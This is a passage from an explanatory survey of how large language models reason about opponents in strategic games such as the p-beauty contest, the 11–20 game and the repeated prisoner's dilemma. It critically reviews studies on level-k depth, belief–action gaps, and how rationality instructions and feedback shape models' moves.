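Neither label mentions rationality or skill, and the prompt does not say that the model is as able as its opponents. Text about the opponents can therefore lower a model's guess without any instruction about the model itself. Kim interprets the result as a sign of self-awareness, but an expectation that AI systems guess lower than people do is enough to explain the difference between the two labels. A prompt that mentions "other AI agents" may already have much of the effect a developer hopes to get by adding the word "rational".

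### The two-player game as a diagnostic

In the two-player game, 0 is the best guess against any opponent, so a model that understood the rules would ignore the description of its opponent. All five models in *Strategizing with AI* changed their guesses depending on the description. Llama's average guess was 18.66 against first-year students and 0.88 against the audience of a conference on economics or the psychology of decision-making. Between the same two opponents, the average fell from 22.58 to 5.54 for Gemini, from 21.70 to 13.88 for Claude and from 25.96 to 16.52 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini again changed least, from 23.60 to 19.54.

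Llama's guess of 18.66 against students shows that it was not using the fact that the lower number always wins, so its 0.88 is not evidence that it had mastered the game. The models apparently forecast the opponent's number from the description and then guess somewhat below it, as they would in a large group.

GPT-4o mini follows this route in one of the published explanations. It wrote that first-year students without training may choose by intuition or at random, so their guesses will be around 50, and two thirds of that is about 33. It then considered that others may think the same way and settled on 22, as close to what the others might average. If the opponent did choose 22, then 22 would only tie, and any lower number would win. The researchers had GPT-4o classify all 500 explanations from the two-player scenarios, and it found none that explained why 0 is at least as good as any other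 number whatever the opponent does. They told Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, that this failure had surprised them more than the models' low guesses. People often fail at this too. In the original experiment, only about 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0.

Teo's idea that models retrieve their answers would explain these guesses differently. If models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game, "students" could lead to a guess of 22 and "conference audience" to a guess of 0 without any forecast of what the opponents will do. Teo's evidence comes from small Qwen 2.5 models, and his account would have to treat the opponents as part of the type of game, since depth here changed while the rules stayed the same. Neither the guesses nor the written explanations show which account is right. The rewordings do show that Llama's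 response was not a stable calculation. The gap between its guesses against students and against the conference audience was 17.8 points in the original wording, 6.1 with the synonyms and 0.9 in the TV show.

Two further studies used the two-player game but described the player instead of the opponent. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis gave agents the profile of a first-year student or of a professor of game theory. GPT-4o averaged 14 as a student and 10.5 as a professor, while Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 28.9 and 25.2. Both models averaged lower as professors, as expected, but the differences were small, and no agent chose 0, even as a professor. This may be partly because each agent had to predict its opponent's number and then choose its own in response, which made it harder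 to notice that no prediction was needed.

The same team's next paper, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), supports this suspicion. It compared an agent that answers in one step with an agent that first forms a view of its opponent. The agents had no profile, a short one (expert or novice) or a full biography. In half the conditions, the agent also had to answer three questions before choosing: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person should do in it. The table shows how many of 100 agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 0. Among the human players the figure was 23.

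| Agent | No profile | No profile, three questions | Short profile | Short profile, three questions | Biography | Biography, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 52 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Opponent first | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three questions raised the count from 2 to 52, although they contain no information about the opponent. Adding a separate step for thinking about the opponent lowered it to 8. Sonnet could evidently find the answer when the prompt drew its attention to the situation, and thinking about the other player made this harder. The lower counts with profiles are partly appropriate, because some of these agents were playing novices, and a convincing novice often misses the answer. Agents with expert profiles did choose 0 more often than those with student profiles. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to choose 0 in most conditions. The exception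 was the one-step agent with a short profile and the three questions, which chose 0 in 14% of cases.

Trencsenyi and colleagues also changed the range of allowed numbers to 100–200. Haiku gave a valid number more often than Sonnet did, and the researchers suspect that the larger model relied more on the familiar version of the game. They then subtracted 100 from the new guesses to compare them with the old ones. This comparison is questionable because a single step of reasoning in the new game gives 100 (two thirds of the midpoint, 150), which is the lowest allowed number, whereas a single step in the standard game gives only 33.

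### The cost of assuming too much rationality

A low guess can't hurt a player in the two-player game, but it can in a larger group. Suppose a model joins 17 people who guess as Nagel's players did when the target was two thirds of the average. Their average guess is 36.73, which puts the target near 24.5 before the model joins. If the model guesses 2.80, Llama's average in this scenario, the target falls to 23.2 and the model misses it by 20.4. If it guesses 22, roughly what GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini averaged, the target is 23.9 and it misses by 1.9.

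Only the nearest guess wins the prize, which makes the difference even greater. A guess of 2.80 wins only if none of the 17 people chooses a number between 2.8 and about 43.7. If each person has a 50% chance of choosing a number in that range, and the target is held fixed, the model wins about one game in 131,000. This assumption probably overstates the model's chances, since numbers around 33 or 22 alone made up close to half of the choices by Nagel's players. A guess of 22 wins unless somebody chooses a number between 22 and about 25.9. If each person has a 10% chance of doing so, the model wins about 17% of its games, three times its equal share of 1 in 18.

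HSE University's news release on the work of Alekseenko and colleagues, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, states that the models often play "too smart" and lose. Alekseenko and colleagues recorded guesses, not wins, and found that the models' average guesses were lower than the human averages in most scenarios. Because the winning guess is also below the human average, the target is a better benchmark. The next table compares the models' averages with the targets in the four 18-player scenarios with a known human average. The targets leave out the model's own small influence on them.

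| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties, 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 12.72 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| Students of various faculties, 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 16.22 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| First-year students, 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.5 | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
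| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.7 | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

Of the 20 model averages, 11 are below the target and 9 above it. Llama is too low in every row, and all five models are too low in the second row. Against the first-year students, though, four of the five guessed too high, and both GPT models guessed too high against the game theorists. The release's verdict is therefore right about Llama and wrong as a general rule. (These are averages of varied answers. Llama's 2.80 has a standard deviation of 7.23, so it must come from many guesses at or near 0 and a few much higher ones.)

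Even the game theorists guessed 18.98 on average, so if a developer truthfully tells an agent that it is facing experts in game theory and the agent responds by guessing 0, it will lose.

The same can happen against AI systems. The 28 models in Kim's experiment guessed about 8.6 on average when told they were playing other AI models. If all 28 played one game together, the target would be near 5.8, and a guess of 5 or 6 would beat the 0 that many of the strongest models typically chose. A few older models guessing 20, 30 or even 50 are enough to keep the target well above 0.

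Scoring models by their distance from equilibrium hides this disadvantage. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* rates a guess as more rational the closer it is to equilibrium. That is fair in a two-player game, but against Nagel's students it would score a guess of 2.80 above a guess of 22.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 20 models, including newer ones, won against recorded guesses by human players when the target was two thirds of the average guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. A 17% win rate would be about an equal share in a group of six, so how good it is depends on the number of people in each session. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before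 answering, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does. This would fit a tendency to overestimate how much people reason, but the win rates alone don't show why a model lost. Players also learned after each round whether they had won, so these are not purely one-shot guesses.

### People guessing against language models

People adjust to language models much as the models adjust to described opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player guessing game with a fraction of two thirds and a prize of £3. Each student chose one number against two fellow participants and another against ChatGPT and Claude. The average was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18.2 points on average. Another 37.7% chose a higher one,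 by 7.3 points on average, and the rest chose the same number.

Much of the fall came from students who switched to 0. Against people, 4.2% of students chose 0, compared with 15.3% (11 students) against the models. Explaining their choice, six of the 11 referred to the models' ability to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. Any common number would split the prize equally, but 0 is the only one where no player gains by switching to another number. A model told that the other players are "rational" might likewise take this to mean either that they reason well or that they will settle on a sensible joint outcome.

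The order of the tasks weakens the result somewhat. Every student played against people first and against the models later, so some of the fall could come from having more time to think. If we exclude the one session, out of four, that began with the three-player game against people, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share choosing 0 still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, though with only 54 students this is borderline.

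The students overestimated their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the game to ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2 in February 2024, and both had answered 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose 0 faced a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and so won the whole prize. Among 17 ordinary people, a guess of 0 almost never wins, because someone else is almost always closer to the target.

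People do not always adjust in this way. *Not Yet* (2026) describes three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and wins those where it sends more than its opponent. The researchers added strategies by language models to the pool of opponents in the second tournament, and the third included as many language model strategies as human ones. The human players hardly changed their strategies, even though the best way to divide the troops depends on what the opponents do. One possible reason is that players who expect cleverer opponents have a clear response in the guessing game, which is to choose a lower number, but in Colonel Blotto they still don't know which battlefields to reinforce.

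## How many steps of others' reasoning a model follows

A model's choice of number in a guessing game does not show the reasoning behind it. A model that accepts a claim about its opponent still has to state what the opponent will do, work out the best response, and submit that response as its move. It can fail at any of these points, so some experiments score the stated belief and the move separately.

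### Beliefs that do not reach the move

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, tested GPT-4 and two older models in a one-shot game with two moves for each player. The opponent earns more from move Y than from move X whatever the model does, and the model's best response to Y is V. A rational opponent who wants only its own points plays Y, so a model told that its opponent is rational should play V.

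When the researchers asked only for a move, GPT-4 chose V in at most 10% of trials. When they first asked it to predict the opponent's move, it predicted Y in 95% to 100% of trials, depending on the payoffs, but then chose V in only 60% to 75%. When they told it that the opponent would play Y, it always chose V. So GPT-4 could predict the opponent's move and could respond to that move when told it, but did not reliably act on its own prediction. In the failures that Fan and colleagues examined, GPT-4 tended to revise its correct prediction when choosing its move, while GPT-3.5 tended to ignore its own.

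The gap has narrowed in newer models, at least in simple games. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, showed models the past moves of an opponent with a fixed strategy and asked for a one-letter answer. In 8.5% of trials with two moves to choose from, GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by best responding to its own stated belief. With three moves, the figure rose to 28.1%.

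Small models do much worse. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker. At each decision, they used a separate query to ask the model what the opponent was likely to be holding. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on a best response to their stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. Because the belief came from a separate query, a mismatch could also mean that the model had acted on a different belief from the one it later stated.

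### One move for each level

These experiments need at most a few steps of reasoning, but the August 2026 study by Zhang and Sarkar goes up to ten. One of its games is a version of the 11–20 game. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes the original, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A naive player requests 20, a level-1 player requests 19, and so on.

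Zhang and Sarkar changed the game's numbers so that the published solution would no longer work. Each player chooses a whole number from 50 to 70 and gets that many points. A player also gets a bonus of 24 points for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 points for choosing exactly 1 less.

Suppose the prompt describes the opponent as Level 5 and defines Level 0 as a player who just maximizes its own points without considering the other's choice. The model then has to reason as follows:

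- Level 0 chooses 70, the largest number.
- Level 1 compares its replies to 70. Choosing 68 pays 92, choosing 69 pays 77 and choosing 70 pays 70, so it chooses 68.
- The same comparison holds at each further level, so levels 2 to 5 choose 66, 64, 62 and 60.
- The model expects 60 and compares its own replies. Choosing 58 pays 82, choosing 59 pays 67 and choosing 70 pays 70, so it should choose 58.

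A model loses points here if it miscounts by one step. If it expects its opponent to choose 62, it will choose 60, which earns no bonus if the opponent also chooses 60. It then gets 60 points, 10 fewer than if it had ignored the opponent and chosen 70.

### Opponents described in words

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro in four games. In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of its claim and the other gets nothing. In the ring game, five players choose numbers from 1 to 20 and earn bonuses for choosing a number exactly 3 below their left neighbour's or exactly 7 above their right neighbour's.

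Each model faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. The model either got a description of the opponent in the prompt or could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves at three noise levels, making four conditions in all, and ran every combination of model, game, opponent level and condition 20 times. The table gives the percentage of correct moves, first with the description and then with past moves at the lowest noise level.

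| Model | 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description, three of the models were usually right. Gemma's accuracy fell only against the two deepest opponents, at levels 8 and 9. Sonnet did well against opponents up to level 3, but against deeper ones it tended to stop one step short. Always stopping short above level 3 would have given it a score of 40% in the two-player games. It scored higher, so it must have got some of the deeper cases right. In every game, between 91% and 100% of its answers were within one step of the correct one.

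To find out where the errors entered, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the predicted opponent move and the chain of intermediate moves from the written reasoning. It did not see the opponent's level or the submitted move. Beliefs and moves agreed closely at almost every depth, and Sonnet's individual steps were sound. Its chains were too short. In the example above, it would typically expect 62 and correctly respond with 60, so the mistake was already in the belief. (The agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the comparison leaves out trials in which the belief or the move matched no single level, and these were more often the confused ones.)

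Sonnet may have struggled because of the prompt's wording more than the depth of reasoning. For levels 0 to 3, the prompt describes the opponent's thinking in ordinary language. For example, a level-3 opponent is "a deeply strategic thinker" who assumes the model is "moderately sophisticated". From level 4 on, the prompt gives a level number and a definition. Zhang and Sarkar warn that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this change from that of greater depth. Sonnet starts to fall short at level 4, where the wording changes, so it may be miscounting from the number. Giving the lower levels by number as well would show whether the wording or the depth is responsible.

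A model could also find some answers without working through every level. In three of the games, the correct move changes by a constant amount from one level to the next, except at the deepest level of the Nash demand game, so a model could work out the first step and extend the pattern. This fails in the ring game, where the moves run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18. Qwen and DeepSeek still got about 86% of those cases right, so they were not just subtracting 3 each time.

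### Opponents known only from their past moves

Without a description, accuracy fell sharply in the auction and the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as a failure to infer the opponent's level from its moves. But their scoring counts only the best response to the opponent's most likely move as correct, and the opponents do not always make that move. Their sampling formula makes it possible to calculate the best response to the noisy opponents the models actually faced.

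The level-5 opponent in the auction bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. The scoring counts a bid of 6 as correct, which earns about 3.0 points on average, but a bid of 7 also beats the opponent's sixes and earns about 3.9. Bidding one higher than the "correct" bid earns more against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, so a player who maximized its average payoff would appear to reason one step too deep. Against a level-0 opponent, which bids randomly, this player would bid 10 when the "correct" bid is 1. It would score 10% overall, or 90% if bids one step off also counted. The four models scored 10% to 18%, or 77.5% to 89.5% with that leeway.

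In the Nash demand game, such a player would score close to 0, as the models did. In the 11–20 game it would score about 80%, and the models scored 80.5% to 90.5%. Zhang and Sarkar report that in 64 of 80 trials against the level-9 opponent in this game, the models chose 70 instead of the "correct" 50. But 70 was the better choice, because that opponent chooses 52 only about 76% of the time, so choosing 50 earns about 68 points on average, while choosing 70 earns 70.

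The ring game fits this account less well, because a payoff-maximizing player would score 44% there and the models scored between 55% and 66%. This suggests that they gave too much weight to the opponents' most common move. In the other games, the models' totals match those of a payoff-maximizing player, but that doesn't prove that they calculated average payoffs. Still, their low scores in the auction and the Nash demand game are poor evidence that they misread their opponents.

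The study also recorded whether a model's reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. In the condition with only past moves, DeepSeek's did so in 65.7% of trials and Sonnet's in 6.0%. All four models were more accurate in trials with such reasoning. Sonnet, for example, was right in 40.3% of them and in 19.3% of the rest. But the study did not assign the models to reason this way, so they may have done it more often in easier trials. The accuracy scores also have the problem just described.

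### Programs that supply the steps

Earlier models needed much more help. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang who co-wrote the level-k study) describes a program that divides the work into separate queries to GPT-4. At the default setting, K = 2, the program first has GPT-4 predict each opponent's next move from the state of the game and that opponent's public history. It then includes these predictions in a final query for the player's own move. At K = 3, GPT-4 also predicts what each opponent expects the others to do. The developer, rather than the model, sets the number of steps by choosing K.

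The researchers tested the program on four games. In the first, five players spend ten rounds trying to guess 0.8 of the average guess. The program won 65% of rounds, averaged across seven kinds of opponents, while GPT-4 won 16% when it answered directly. A single prompt that asked GPT-4 to predict the others' moves before choosing its own won 40%, so both the prediction and the separate queries mattered. In the second game, players bid for water during a ten-day drought, and the program raised average survival from 6.5 rounds to 9.0. In the third, a negotiation over fruit and vegetables, it raised the win rate from 39% to 59%. In the last, a set of role-played social situations, it made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

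The win rate in the negotiation is a poor measure of depth of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar analyse a simplified version in which each player makes a single claim. If one player claims some of the items, the best response is to claim the rest. The best response to that is the original claim, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

More depth did not always help either. Against opponents who answered directly in the guessing game, K = 3 won 77% of rounds and K = 2 won 82%. Against K = 2 opponents, K = 3 won 60% and K = 2 won 52%. Each figure comes from about 100 rounds, so both differences could be chance, but they fit the theory that the best depth is one step more than the opponent's.

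Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can reach this depth without such a program. In their main version of the guessing game, Kader and Lee gave six models the same single prompt and found that OpenAI's o1 and two other early reasoning models reasoned at least one to two levels deeper on average than three standard models. The standard models could choose a best response when told the other players' moves, so their shallower reasoning was not due to an inability to compute one.

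Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, combined a model with a simulator. They first asked Llama-2-70B for a move many times and treated the mixture of answers as a level-0 strategy. They then told the model what its opponent was likely to play, collected its replies, and used simulated games to choose which to keep for the next level. One version of the method responds only to the level just below, another to all earlier levels equally, and a third to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far.

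In Colonel Blotto, the troop allocation game, responding only to the level just below produced a cycle that repeated every three rounds. Each strategy beat the one before it but could lose to the one before that. The other two versions settled on mixtures that were much harder to exploit. All three did at least as well as asking Llama directly. A higher level is therefore not necessarily a better player, since in some games a move is good only against the level it answers.

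### What "rational" leaves open

In the modified 11–20 game, telling a model that its opponent is rational narrows the model's choices much less than telling it the opponent's level. A rational player never chooses 69, because 69 does better than 70 only if the opponent is fairly likely to choose 70, and in that case 68 does better still. A model told that its opponent is rational can rule out 69 for the opponent, so it has no reason to choose 67 itself, which leaves 19 of the 21 numbers. Even common knowledge of rationality removes only the odd numbers. All 11 even numbers remain because the best responses run in a circle, from 70 down to 50 and back to 70. If the model is instead told that its opponent is at level 5, and level 0 is defined, only 58 remains.

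A model told only "The other player is rational" has to fall back on a default number of steps of reasoning to follow. Teo found that in Qwen 2.5 models this default depends on model size, so two agents given the same instruction could follow different numbers of steps.

It also has to define level 0, because a level number alone doesn't determine the right answer. If level 0 meant choosing at random between 50 and 70, the best response would be 70, because the expected bonus for choosing 68 is only about 1.5 points. Every later level would then shift by one step, so a level-5 opponent would choose 62 and the right answer would be 60.

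Finally, the model has to estimate how reliably the opponent follows its own reasoning. If a level-9 opponent always chooses 52, the best response is 50. If it chooses 52 only three times out of four, the model should give up the bonus for undercutting 52 and choose a number close to 70.

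## Repeated games and evidence that contradicts the instruction

In a one-shot game, a model can judge how the other players reason only from its prompt. In a repeated game, it also sees their moves, which can contradict the prompt. For example, a model told that the other players are rational might see one of them guess 80 when the target is two thirds of the average guess.

### How moves should change the belief

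Suppose the instruction makes a model 95% sure that a particular player is rational. The model assumes that a player who isn't rational picks numbers at random from 0 to 100. A rational player has no reason to guess above 66.7 but might do so by mistake, say 1% of the time. A random player does so a third of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each guess multiplies the odds that the player is rational by the ratio of these chances. If the model considers only whether a guess is above 66.7, the update runs:

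- Before the first guess, the odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.
- A guess of 80 multiplies them by 0.01/0.333 = 0.03. They fall to 0.57 to 1, a probability of 36%.
- A second guess of 80 brings the probability below 2%.

A guess of 30 raises the probability only from 95% to 96.6%, because a random player also guesses 66.7 or lower two thirds of the time. It would take about nine such guesses to offset one guess of 80.

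The result depends heavily on how often rational players make mistakes. If they do so 10% of the time, the model's confidence is still 85% after the first guess of 80. Under Bayes' rule, a model that starts at 100% stays there whatever it observes. The sentence "The other players are rational" specifies neither the mistake rate nor the starting confidence, and because it is stated as fact, a model might well treat it as certain.

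Most play in a guessing game is consistent with the instruction that the other players are rational. Nagel's players averaged 36.73 in the first round, and a group of rational players could produce the same average. Such an average contradicts the forecast that everyone will choose 0, so a model that made this forecast should drop it, but the model can still treat the players as rational.

### Repeated guessing games

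Kader and Lee had each of their six models play ten rounds in a group of 11 copies of itself, with a fraction of two thirds. After each round, every player was told the average, the target and, privately, whether it had won. OpenAI's o1 guessed lowest in the first round, at about level 2, while most of the others started nearer level 0 or level 1. By round 10, five of the six models were guessing close to 0, but Gemini 1.5 Flash had reached only about level 3, or 14.8. The reasoning models approached 0 sooner than the standard ones, and o1 was the fastest.

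None of this requires believing that the other players are rational. If every player guesses two thirds of the previous round's average, a first-round average of 50 falls to 33.3 in round 2, 14.8 in round 4 and 1.3 in round 10. Five of the models finished about where this rule leads, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came down more slowly.

Kader and Lee also ran a version with a fraction of four thirds, where the equilibrium is 100. o1 again started closest to the equilibrium and the other five models started at level 0, but all except Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the equilibrium by round 10. Repeatedly multiplying the last average by four thirds takes a group from 50 to above 100 in three steps, so models that had not worked out the equilibrium could still reach it by following the feedback. In games like these, a rationality instruction would probably have the most effect in the first few rounds, before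 feedback leads groups with and without the instruction to the same choices.

Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, gave models both feedback and a true description of some of their opponents. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, an older Google model, played in groups of ten for five rounds. Lu programmed nine, five or one of the ten players to choose 0 in every round, and told the models that some of their opponents did this. Both models moved towards 0, and they moved faster when more players were programmed this way. PaLM sometimes jumped to 0 in the second round, while GPT-3.5 lowered its choices gradually. With only one programmed player, PaLM did not always converge.

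Converging to 0 more slowly when there are fewer fixed players can be good play. If all the models in a group choose the same positive number, that number beats 0 as long as they hold at least eight of the ten places. Nine models facing one fixed player can therefore stay above 0 and win. With five models and five fixed players, a shared positive number loses to 0, and GPT-3.5 earned nothing in that condition. Despite the description, the models tended in the first round to choose a number they expected to be popular, often the middle of the range, and they moved to 0 only after seeing some of the results.

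Lu also tested groups that mixed the two models. Ten copies of PaLM kept guessing around 50, but in mixed groups both models' guesses fell. Lu concludes that mixed groups learn faster, and repeats this in the published version, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025). A simpler mechanism may explain the drop in PaLM's guesses, since its explanations show that it sometimes copied the previous winning number. When ten players all choose 50, they tie and 50 wins every round. If one of them chooses 33 instead, the average is 48.3, the target is 32.2, and 33 wins. PaLM can then copy 33 without considering how that player reasons.

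### Inferring how deeply an opponent reasons

A player can follow the average downwards without learning much about any one opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which the opponent's way of reasoning matters more. Mentalization is the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and to use those inferences in one's own choices.

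In their inspection game, the model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and the opponent plays an employer who can inspect or not. The employer is an algorithm that anticipates how the employee will react to its choices. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 and DeepSeek's chat model earned 0.359. Both worked in fewer than 5% of rounds, so the employer could easily predict their choices.

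The researchers then tried a predict-first prompt, in which the model predicts the employer's move and the prediction determines the best response. This raised GPT-4.1's earnings to 0.556 and DeepSeek's to 0.502. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so accurate prediction can't explain these two models' gains. More likely, the changing predictions made their moves vary, which made them harder to exploit.

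The second game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, so that models could not rely on habits tied to the usual names. Each player played 40 rounds against an algorithm at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. As the opponent became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell steeply, though less steeply with the predict-first prompt.

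Sohail and colleagues fitted a statistical model to infer players' likely beliefs about their opponent's level from their moves. The right response is to play one level above the opponent, and by this measure GPT-5 usually did so against opponents at all three levels. People clearly did so only against the level-0 opponent. This comparison leaves out the 45% of rounds in which the statistical model found no dominant belief. Players who adapted correctly more often by this measure did not score significantly higher.

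The comparison with people also somewhat favours GPT-5, because people had three seconds for each move and met all three opponents in sequence, while each run of GPT-5 met one opponent and had no such time limit. But GPT-5 could adjust both to an opponent that barely reasoned and to one that reasoned two levels deep. With 40 moves to learn from, a model like this has little need for an instruction about how its opponent thinks.

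Teo reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the older Qwen 2.5 models, which he describes as staying at one level of reasoning throughout a game. His evidence comes from a four-player, ten-round public goods game. Each player gets 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the human data he used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

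Teo takes this as a sign that the models do not revise their beliefs between rounds. But each model's partners were other copies in the same configuration, and their contributions were also steady or rising, so little in their play contradicted any initial belief. Groups of people usually include some who contribute little, and the others reduce their contributions in response. In a separate test, Teo told the models how much the other players contributed on average. For each extra token the others contributed, the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature, which is close to the human range. A model that responds like this to a stated average might also respond to a partner who stopped contributing, but that rarely happened in Teo's groups.

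At all but one temperature, the 32-billion-parameter model did not contribute less in the announced last round. This is better evidence for Teo's view, because contributing in that round can no longer encourage anyone. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models, which would fit other researchers' finding that newer models defect in the last round.

### Forgiveness and taking turns

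In a dilemma, a player who defects once may be selfish, may have made a mistake, or may be testing the other's reaction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted players. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0.

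One scripted player defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but the opponent never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 90 points by defecting. It would have scored 72 if it had cooperated again from round 2 on.

When the researchers told GPT-4 exactly what the scripted player would do, it defected from the first round, which is the best response and earns 95 points. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. Like the higher rate of mistakes in the Bayesian example, this description makes one bad move less informative. A rationality instruction could have the reverse effect, because a model that takes "rational" to mean that every move is deliberate has more reason to treat a single defection as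 a sign of the other player's intentions.

GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. If both choose the first player's favourite, that player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose the second player's favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a scripted partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. It earned 50 points in ten rounds and would have earned 85 by alternating in step with its partner.

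The model had nevertheless noticed that its partner was alternating. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same game. When they asked it to make a prediction before choosing its own move, it began to alternate from round 5. As in the one-shot games that Fan and colleagues studied, the difficulty was in acting on a correct prediction, and telling the model that its partner is rational would not obviously help with that.

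The predict-first prompt also helped GPT-4 play with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, it increased coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and raised people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made joint cooperation slightly more common without a measurable change in scores. Participants were also more likely to think they were playing with another person.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

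These experiments all stop after a limited number of rounds. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies what happens if a game goes on forever. Kang's theorem states that, if all players meet certain conditions, then with probability 1 there comes a round after which their play stays close to some Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The main conditions are:

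- Each player updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule.
- Each player's initial beliefs leave room for what actually happens. Economists call this a "grain of truth", and it means that nothing that can occur has a probability of zero in the player's mind.
- Each player eventually follows a plan that is nearly the best one given its beliefs, at least in the situations that actually arise.

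The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium in definite moves.

Classic versions of this result assume that players always calculate an exact best response. In Kang's version, the player instead draws one hypothesis about its opponent, in proportion to how likely it thinks each hypothesis is, and best responds as if that hypothesis were true. This may be closer to how language models work, because a model draws its answer from a range of possible answers. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from this procedure is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. A player who puts 90% on one hypothesis and 10% on another therefore loses at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 in expectation. This loss shrinks as the evidence comes to favour one hypothesis.

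The theorem does not require players to know that the others are rational, and telling them so could violate its second condition. If a model gives irrational moves a probability of zero and an opponent then makes one, the model cannot update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the guarantee no longer applies. A model that is only 95% sure its opponents are rational still gives those moves some probability, so it keeps its grain of truth.

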